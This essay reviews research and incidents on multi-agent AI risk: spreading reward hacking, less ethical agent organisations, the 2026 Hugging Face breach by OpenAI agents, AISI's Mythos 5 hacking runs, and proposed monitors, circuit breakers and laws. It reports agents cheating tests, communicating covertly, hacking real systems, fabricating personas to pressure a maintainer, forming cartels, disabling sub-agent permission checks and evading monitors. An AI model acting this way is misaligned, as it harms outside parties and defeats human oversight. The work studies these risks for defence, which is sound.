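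Copies might also have fewer conflicts than agents from rival companies, since their training gives them the same general habits and aims. But their instructions can still bring them into conflict. Anderson describes an experiment by Anthropic in which Claude agents shared a codebase and were told to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware for sabotage. Copies that cooperate easily may also find it easier to break rules together.

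### How much does diversity help?

Using different models removes some shared causes of failure. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and then simulated voting. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that voting would have brought if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of the instructions.

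The repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment also suggests that changing the programming language does little to prevent shared failures. According to Shape of Code, two or more programs failed together on 426 inputs in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust. In total, 429 inputs caused shared failures in at least one language, so at least 416 caused them in all three.

Diversity can also make a group worse if it brings in weaker members. When Chen combined models of unequal quality in groups of three, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member on the harder of two test sets. With models of similar quality, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points.

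Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a drop in correlation may achieve so little when one model checks another. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both will then accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Replacing the second model with one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and this joint rate to 3.3%. But if the new model accepts 15% of false claims, the joint rate is 4.3% even with the lower correlation, no better than with the original pair.

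Gorbett and colleagues measured the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, across pairs drawn from 15 open models. They used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A checker's accuracy may therefore matter more to a developer than which company made it. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family. This still makes sense as protection against a trigger that affects only one family, but it would not protect against a mistake that both families learned from similar data.

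Overlapping training data may be one reason models from different companies make the same mistakes, and a buyer usually cannot inspect that data. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that accurate models are more alike, so a developer who picks the best model from each company may also be picking the ones that share the most errors.

Using different models also requires more testing. Five models need five sets of tests, plus checks for shared errors in each of the ten pairs. Each time a supplier updates one model, the developer has to repeat that model's tests and the four comparisons that include it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. To be 95% confident that a failure happens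 less than once in a billion uses, a tester would need about 3 billion trials without a failure.

A checker that works differently may help more than another language model. Suppose the bank's document reader mistakenly takes a company's revenue from last year's column. A second reader from another developer might well make the same mistake, because the table's layout is confusing. An ordinary program that compares the new figure with the one in last year's report would find them identical and flag the match for a person to check.

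## Do groups of agents behave worse than their members?

Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict what the group will do. If we ascribe to a termite colony the goal of maintaining its mound, we can predict that the colony will close a hole someone breaks in it, but we can predict very little about where any particular termite will go. The same test works for a single AI agent, so saying that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something doesn't imply that it has feelings.

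A group can have a goal in this sense without being good at reaching it. Agents that come to rely on one another might also act to keep the group running, even if none would try to preserve itself when working alone. The examples that Hammond and colleagues knew of in 2025 came from simpler systems, such as robots that built structures together without a central controller, and none posed an obvious risk.

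A group may also behave badly without a goal of its own. Its members might pick up bad behaviour from one another, or divide a job so that none of them considers the harm the whole job could do. To find out whether a group is worse than its members, researchers have to compare it with the same model doing the same task alone.

### Does cheating spread between agents?

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made this comparison for reward hacking, or passing a check by exploiting its flaws. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. They were told not to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain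 if a task was impossible. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the wrong answer it expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's latest code and marked it "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

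The gap between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. The live teams had also produced their own files, so accepted cheats probably appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy. A later experiment avoided this by varying how many accepted cheats the file contained.

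| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The effect is still very large, and a single example accounts for most of it. But it does not hold for every model: Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so the overall figures mainly reflect that model. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

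The evidence suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat both because the label implies permission and because the code shows them a method that works. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the same code came with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them went on to cheat.

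### One cheater among 256

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents always submitted correct code. The remaining agents cheated 44% of the time when they had at least one cheating neighbour and 2% when they had none. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

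The planted cheater cannot have caused most of the early cheating, because it had only six neighbours and about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network (11%) cheated early. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those that saw an empty file. An agent may therefore start to cheat because honest work keeps failing, even if nobody around it has cheated.

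Copying also depended on the problem. The networks used two problems, and on the second, no agent copied the planted cheater in 3,055 submissions. Apart from the planted agents, Vaid did not choose which agents had cheating neighbours, so some of the gap between 44% and 2% may reflect differences between networks.

Warnings from honest agents helped, but their timing mattered. When the file had no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it.

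*Mind viruses* (Anderson, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about how easily bad ideas spread. It studied ideas that pass from agent to agent and found the risks easy to mitigate for now, though it adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really spread. The result may also be compatible with the programming experiments. In those, the cheat helped agents pass a test they could not otherwise pass, and an idea that helps an agent with its own task probably needs little persuasion to spread.

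### Organisations that act worse than a single agent

In Vaid's experiments, agents acted differently when other agents were present. A group can also behave worse because of how it divides its work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents and groups on the same 12 tasks, in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. Most of the research team worked at Anthropic.

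In ten of the tasks, AI agents acting as managers, specialists and interns at a consultancy exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US regulator had accused a company of breaking the law. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and in the real case a lender had pursued them through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a team of AI programmers built one system to recommend news and another to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

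The researchers scored the ethics of the consultancy's proposals against the published principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software, they measured how much misinformation it recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from groups gave the groups an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents also refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in the consultancy tasks.

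The agents' messages suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their part without considering them. Some agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. On the news task, one agent had written a fairly balanced method of ranking articles but approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, so review by another agent can fail to provide real oversight.

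Anderson points out that a group may behave worse because its members make one another worse, or because the group as a whole is less aligned than any member. The consultancy fits the second description better. An agent that calculates a bank's expected profits may act just as it would alone, and the harm may come from how the other agents use its figures. The mathematical result about agents that are corrigible alone but not together is similar, though it concerns agents' choices about waiting for approval.

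Using a newer model largely removed the problem on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows the group's ethics score minus the single agent's, with both scored from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

On the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in a group, so the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for OpenAI's models, even when they scored with OpenAI's own published rules. GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, and groups running GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Changing the consultancy's size or structure made little difference across 90 versions, so the model and the task seem to matter more than how the group is organised.

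Agents can also come into conflict because they have conflicting instructions, as in Anthropic's experiment with a shared codebase. Anderson worries that as training makes agents more determined, a small mistake in their instructions could start such a conflict in a group meant to cooperate.

Training for competition can have side effects too. In a simulated business competition, Claude agents lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it trained Claude Opus 4.8 without either, the behaviour disappeared.

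### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At a security conference on August 5, OpenAI spoke publicly for the first time about how the agents had worked together, Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of unauthorised communication to May 12. During training, an agent that was supposed to work in isolation left a note for others in an internal service they could all reach. More agents began using the service as a message board. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant it was and erased the messages when they rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed testing its models' hacking abilities, and by July 8 the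 agents had a new message board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI studying the records. Two of them work for the evaluation group METR and the third for Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the new board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

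The agents were mostly trying to pass a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents worked out early on how to get the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found each answer. They looked for ways to fool the grader, and many attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how it worked. OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

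The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. It called the incident a "warning shot" and identified four patterns behind it: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

### Did the group have a goal of its own?

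By Dennett's test, there is a reasonable case that it did. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so would probably ruin their own chance of passing. Assuming a goal of fooling the grader for everyone predicts this better than assuming each agent aimed to pass its own task. The project also outlasted individual agents. When the agent that had started the board was running out of budget, it sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then assigned work to many others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

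This is probably closer to the collective agency that Hammond and colleagues had in mind than anything they knew of in 2025. But the group's goal differed only slightly from its members' goals, since most of them wanted to pass a test they could not pass honestly. Some of the agents that made sacrifices already thought their attempts were spoiled, so they had little to lose. The group was also poorly organised at times. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

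Anderson argues that groups of this kind will tend to have more ambitious goals than typical agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to seek help, and an agent whose goal requires influence over others has more reason to spread it. He calls the evidence from this incident mixed. The agents looked for help when they got stuck, which fits his argument, but the group kept to the modest goal of passing its test.

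Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90% joined in. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent showed that a way in worked. Some agents clearly responded to others. One hesitated because its task did not authorise it to harm real systems, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead. Another reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

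The group occasionally restrained its members too. One agent asked for permission to email a stranger about access to some data, another objected, and the first dropped the idea. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part and that some tried to stop a transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In only three to six cases did an agent even consider alerting a person, and none did.

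### What else could explain the attack?

Nobody ran the same agents without a message board, so the incident lacks the comparison that the experiments had. Other causes could account for much of the behaviour.

OpenAI was testing the models with reduced safeguards, including weaker refusals of hacking requests, and without its usual monitoring of the agents' reasoning. In later tests, adding the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses made the models less likely to attack the systems around them, at least 100 times less likely in the best case. The conditions the agents worked under may therefore have mattered more than the presence of other agents.

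The agents that joined the board were also atypical. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged or excused something it was already doing. The 90% figure comes from this small minority, so we can't infer from it what an ordinary agent would have done after reading the board.

Training probably also played a part. OpenAI had trained its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them on shared tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and many had impossible tasks, so some might have made the same bad choice without influence from the others.

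The records were also far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They caught several of its mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. We can be much more confident about the broad outline of what happened than about why particular agents acted as they did.

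In Vaid's experiments, the same model cheated more once it saw that a teammate had cheated, which makes it more plausible that the board had some effect of its own. But those experiments used a programming problem, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect in an attack that lasted several days.

### The Mythos 5 case

A second case, also from July 2026, involved much less collaboration. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set seven models a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

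In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

The agents in different runs were separate, but one left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. As in the OpenAI case, agents communicated through what they left in places others could reach. But a single persistent agent was responsible for most of the harmful behaviour here, so the case is stronger evidence about what one agent may do than about how a group affects its members' behaviour.

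It has similar confounds. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, errors in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, although in other runs it misbehaved even when it had everything it needed. Nobody had told it not to deceive people. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world.

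### Is a swarm just a way of managing prompts?

The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that talk of swarms makes a mundane technique sound frightening. In his view, a swarm is mainly a way to keep requests to the language model short. An agent works in a loop, and each request includes a record of what has happened so far. The model performs worse as that record gets longer, so the program gives one step of the job to a second loop that starts with its own short request.

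This describes many systems in which an orchestrator creates helpers well, but it does not fit the attack on Hugging Face. Readers pointed out that the agents there had separate tasks and no common manager. In an update on September 1, 2026, Newport accepted that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops, which did little or no managing of other loops. He also noted reports that the model had been tuned for cooperation, which might make the communication less surprising.

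His doubts about the agents' quoted reasoning are harder to answer. A model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer, and a model that has read many stories about rogue AI may produce text that sounds like them. Vaid is cautious about written reasoning because of the first problem, and gives more weight to the experiments that changed only a label. In the Hugging Face case, the number of messages and the number of agents that joined can be established without trusting the reasoning, but most claims about the agents' motives depend on it being accurate.

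One reader defended talk of beliefs and goals because it leads to predictions. For example, the agents probably would not have done much of what they did if they had not believed that the grader would check their methods. This is Dennett's test again, and researchers could try it by telling some agents exactly how the grader works and comparing them with the rest. Newport's practical conclusion also still holds after the correction. He argues that companies are responsible for the damage when they connect such loops to powerful tools and leave them unsupervised, whatever one calls the result.

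### What follows for bounded units?

The agents in both incidents were strong, general models that could write and run code, and many of the OpenAI agents had enough budget to work for days. MAKER's units, by contrast, return a single move and have no tools. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what happens when limits fail than of how groups behave when their limits hold.

OpenAI had tried to impose one such limit by isolating the agents from one another. Such a limit holds for a group only if no member can open a new channel, and these agents could. They were able to find flaws in the software around them, and they all had access to the same service. A unit that can do arithmetic but cannot run other programs would not have had a comparable opportunity.

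Weaker units may still copy bad behaviour they see. Vaid tested two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, which had no tools and gave a single reply. They, too, cheated more when they could see a cheat that had been accepted. These models are the closest in the experiments to bounded units, and the result suggests that limiting what a unit can read from its peers may matter as much as making it small.

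Some evidence supports limiting agents' memory. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect had gone. But at OpenAI, an agent's notes helped its successor keep looking for ways to cheat.

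Limits on computing time might also have helped. OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the incident. The attack also slowed after many agents, including its most important coordinators, stopped at once early on July 12. The slowdown is weak evidence, since the agents had also failed to find what they were looking for.

Narrow jobs may have a drawback that the proposals for bounded units do not fully address. In the consultancy experiment, the agents with narrow jobs were the ones that overlooked the ethical problems, and a stricter limit on information would make this worse. Suppose the bank asks its agents for a lending plan that raises profits. A calculator that receives only columns of figures would carry out every step correctly but could not detect that the plan charges one ethnic group more than another.

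## How could a dangerous aggregate be noticed and limited?

If no single agent can detect that a plan is harmful, someone has to look at what the agents are doing together, because checking each one separately can miss the harm. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. As Anderson describes it, the hackers had Claude split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and hand them to other Claude agents. This got past both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic had all the pieces of the record because every agent ran on its models, but no one has them all when the agents come from many companies.

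### Signs of a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for three signs of a patchwork AGI, because it would not arrive as a new model that someone could test. In the controlled agent market they recommend, the operator would hold all the data. The last column of the table shows who probably has it today.

| Sign | Data needed | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Groups regularly solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across many kinds of work | Results for the group and for each member on the same tasks | A company that runs the whole group; in an open network, nobody |
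| New combinations of agents produce new abilities at a rising rate | A dated record of which agents worked together and what they achieved | Services that match agents with jobs, for their own customers |
| Some agents form a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information | Who contacts whom, how often and how much | Cloud and messaging services, for their own traffic |

A group can appear to show the first sign just by trying more often. Suppose one agent solves a problem 20% of the time. At least one of ten agents that never communicate will then solve it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the group can recognise the right answer, it will seem to have an ability that none of its members has alone. A fair test would compare the group with the same number of separate attempts.

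The second sign, a rising rate of new abilities, is included because general ability might grow gradually, without crossing an obvious threshold. But the rate could also rise because the models improved or because more people were trying things out. A tester could separate these causes by putting the new models into old combinations.

A network of 1,000 agents, each in regular contact with 10 others, can illustrate the third sign. About 1% of all possible pairs are linked, so a random set of 20 agents would have about two links among its 190 pairs. A set of 20 with 150 links would stand out. If it lasted for weeks, it might be what Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core", but a busy payroll team could look similar. An observer would also need to know the agents' skills and tools, and whether the cluster was gathering resources or suddenly solving harder problems.

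Agents can also disappear, restart and copy themselves, so one lasting cluster may look like a series of short-lived ones. A map of direct messages would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they communicated through a shared service.

### Do developers test groups of agents?

Developers can easily collect evidence of the first kind by running a model alone and in a group on the same tasks. They publish many test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers teams of five and ten agents, as well as a lead agent that could create any number of sub-agents. On a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the team of ten got 93.6% right, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. The team was also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens.

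These tests measured score, speed and cost. The card's safety and alignment sections list no comparable group tests, and Anthropic begins its assessment of catastrophic risks with what individual models can do. But speed can matter for safety. If the same gain applied to hacking, a break-in that takes one agent six hours would take a team about one hour, leaving defenders much less time to respond.

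Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again reports that teams work faster at a higher cost. It also reports that Anthropic, while monitoring its own use of the model, found very rare cases in which the model launched sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. Limiting each sub-agent gives no protection if the agent that launches it can remove the limit.

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending-machine businesses. As of late August 2026, the only group tests Anderson counted in system cards were this one and the Opus 5 tests. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price-fixing in the arena. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about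 1 time in 10. Fable 5 also interacted much more with the other agents, which may explain part of the difference.

A week after Anderson's article, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added tests for unwanted communication between agents. In one test, an agent with a web-browsing task had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board. Messages there encouraged it to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. On hacking tasks like those behind the Hugging Face attack, Sol speculated about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of sampled runs, compared with under 4% for Astra.

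The board contained only messages that OpenAI had prepared, with no other agents taking part. The test therefore measures whether one agent resists bad suggestions, not how a group would develop over several days. OpenAI notes that none of these measurements covers contact between agents working for the same user, which it had seen in internal testing. Astra may also have behaved well partly because it recognised tests more often. In a separate comparison on coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

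None of these group tests measures whether a team can do something dangerous that none of its members can do alone, such as help someone build a biological weapon. The tests also use strong general models, so they provide little evidence about groups of small, restricted ones.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade and cooperate inside a controlled market with four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They expect any one layer to fail sometimes and hope the layers will fail for different reasons. A single shared weakness, such as a falsified activity log, could defeat all four at once, as a shared weakness could with copies that vote.

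One tool of market design is a deposit. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent puts money into an account that a program controls. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the program pays the deposit to the victim or into an insurance pool. If an owner could gain $1,000 by cheating and the overseer catches 1 cheat in 10, the deposit would have to exceed $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable. A deposit that large could shut out small firms. A deposit also does little to deter agents that aren't trying to make money, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which were trying to pass a test.

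The minimum standards for agents include a reliable off switch. When an authorised overseer stops an agent, the software must also find and stop every job the agent has passed to others. Otherwise, if the bank's orchestrator had sent filings to document readers at another company, those readers would keep working after the orchestrator stopped. Every handoff therefore needs an entry in a register, and an agent can defeat the switch by creating unregistered helpers. There must also be a safe way to restart the work if the stop was a mistake.

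Agents can learn where a monitoring system's limits are and stay just below them. If an alarm sounds at 1,000 transactions a minute, agents may settle at 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend hidden limits that change over time. When activity crosses the current limit, trained overseers receive an alert, investigate and intervene if necessary. But honest companies won't know exactly what limits they have to comply with, and a busy group of agents might set off more alerts than the overseers can investigate.

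Insurance is one of the outside controls. An agent would need a policy before it could take on a role such as making payments. The insurer would examine the agent's safeguards, then set a premium or refuse cover. If insured agents caused harm together, their policies could compensate the victim even if nobody could work out which agent was most to blame. But insurers depend on most claims arriving separately. If 1,000 insured agents run on the same model, one flaw could lead to 1,000 claims at once.

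The market as a whole also faces what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. The market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so could also let harm out. The researchers suggest having people approve important outputs but doubt that people could keep up. At one minute per output, a reviewer can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so a group with 10,000 outputs a day would need 21 reviewers to check them all. Many of the proposed measures still need development, and nobody has tested the four layers together.

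### Caps on agents, connections and spending

A cap on the number of agents is easy to evade, since a company with a limit of 100 could spread 1,000 agents across ten subsidiaries. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those created by other agents, an identity that it cannot forge and that is linked to its legal owner. A regulator could then count all the agents under one owner, but would still miss ten unrelated companies whose agents work closely together.

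The number of agents is also a poor measure of danger. MAKER made more than three million calls to harmless units to solve its puzzle, while five copies of a frontier model with unrestricted internet access could do serious damage.

Limiting which agents can message each other makes a group easier to monitor. If 100 agents can all message one another, there are 4,950 pairs to monitor. If they instead work in ten teams of ten, and only one member of each team can contact the other teams, the total falls to 495, with 45 pairs inside each team and 45 between teams. Tomašev and colleagues suggest similar barriers between different kinds of work. An agent that runs code, for example, would have to go through a monitored gateway to reach private data.

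The barriers make it easier to notice and slow the spread of bad behaviour, but any agent can still reach any other in three steps. The barriers also make the group less capable, since agents that cannot share the decisive facts tend to make worse decisions. In an open network, agents can bypass the barriers by leaving messages on public websites.

A cap on total spending works even when the agents are hard to count, as long as all their budgets come out of one account. But a fixed sum buys more ability as prices fall. If the price of a given ability halves every year, the same budget buys eight times as much after three years. A group that sells its services could also pay for its own growth, so the cap has to cover everything the group spends, including money it earned itself.

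Tomašev and colleagues would add limits that tighten automatically. If an agent creates others unusually fast, or a group takes an unusual share of the available computing power, the system would isolate the agents involved and restrict their resources. An automatic response matters because agents can multiply quickly. If a person took an hour to respond to an alarm, a group that doubles every ten minutes would by then be 64 times as large.

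### Stopping the whole group

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and Tomašev and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for agents. A sudden rise in transactions, or in the number of new tools agents make, would trigger one. A mild response would slow particular agents down or charge them more for each transaction. A severe one would pause all non-essential activity in the market. Normal work would resume only after overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

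False alarms could make a breaker impractical. If it checks the group once a minute and wrongly trips on 1 check in 10,000, it will cause a false stop about once a week. Reducing that to once a year would require an error rate of about 1 in 500,000. Raising the threshold would help, but the breaker would then miss more real problems. Stopping can also do harm, for example by leaving a payment half made.

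OpenAI has built something similar for its own models. After the Hugging Face attack, it extended monitoring to all internal work in which Astra models use tools. The system alerts people who can stop the work, and OpenAI paused any work that did not yet comply with its new safeguards. However, in tests where OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the internal monitors, and a breaker that relies on monitors cannot respond to what they miss.

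OpenAI can do this because it controls both the agents and the computers they run on. In an open network, someone would need the authority to stop other companies' agents, and there would have to be rules about who pays for an unnecessary stop. Whoever held that authority would also have a great deal of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take over the central controls and disable them or use them as a weapon.

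### Would the law cover a group of small models?

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. It presumes a model is powerful enough to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The threshold applies to each model separately, so twenty models that each took 10²⁴ operations to train would all fall below it, even if they work as one group and their training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in total.

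The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, considering factors such as its autonomy, tools and number of users. This could cover an important member of a group, but the designation would still apply to that model and not to the group.

The gap matters less for most of today's groups, which consist of copies of a frontier model. If that model is above the threshold, its developer has to assess and reduce the systemic risks its use could create, which can include risks from groups of copies. The Act also has rules for AI systems in sensitive areas, whatever the size of the models inside them. For example, if the bank's agents together assessed people's creditworthiness, they could count as a single high-risk system, although the duties for such systems have not yet taken effect. Neither set of rules fits an open network well, because it has no single provider.

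California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act would not cover even a very large company if all its models were small.

A law requiring approval for each new model would have a similar gap, since groups of approved models would go unexamined unless the regulator chose to test them too. Evaluators inside a company could at least examine how the company runs its own agents together.

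### Models, systems or developers?

Rules about models are the easiest to apply. Few companies train frontier models, they know before training roughly how much computing power a model will need, and a fix to one model can reach every copy. But testers cannot anticipate all the tools and other agents that customers will connect to a model.

When the danger comes from a combination, rules about whole systems fit it better. In the office with three connected agents, an inspector would consider the private files, the incoming messages and the outgoing email together. But such systems change all the time. If the office passes an inspection on Monday and adds a new tool on Tuesday, the result may no longer be reliable. Many small businesses that connect agents also have nobody who could assess the combination.

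Rules for developers can cover what happens before a model's release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a rule that applied only to released products would have come too late. Rules could also cover a developer's agents as a whole, such as by requiring the developer to limit their total number or monitor the services they share. These rules would not cover a group that a customer builds from several developers' models.

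Tomašev and colleagues suggest company law as a guide to assigning blame. The law can hold a company liable for harm as a single legal entity, and they think it could treat a group of agents similarly. But unlike a company, a group of agents may have no registered owners or assets.

Suppose three suppliers provide the office's records, inbox and dispatch agents, and each agent meets its own safety standard. If an outsider steals the client files, the office is the natural party to hold responsible, because it chose to connect all three. If the agents had found one another on an open network, nobody would have chosen to connect them, and a court would have to divide the blame among their owners, who might be in three different countries.
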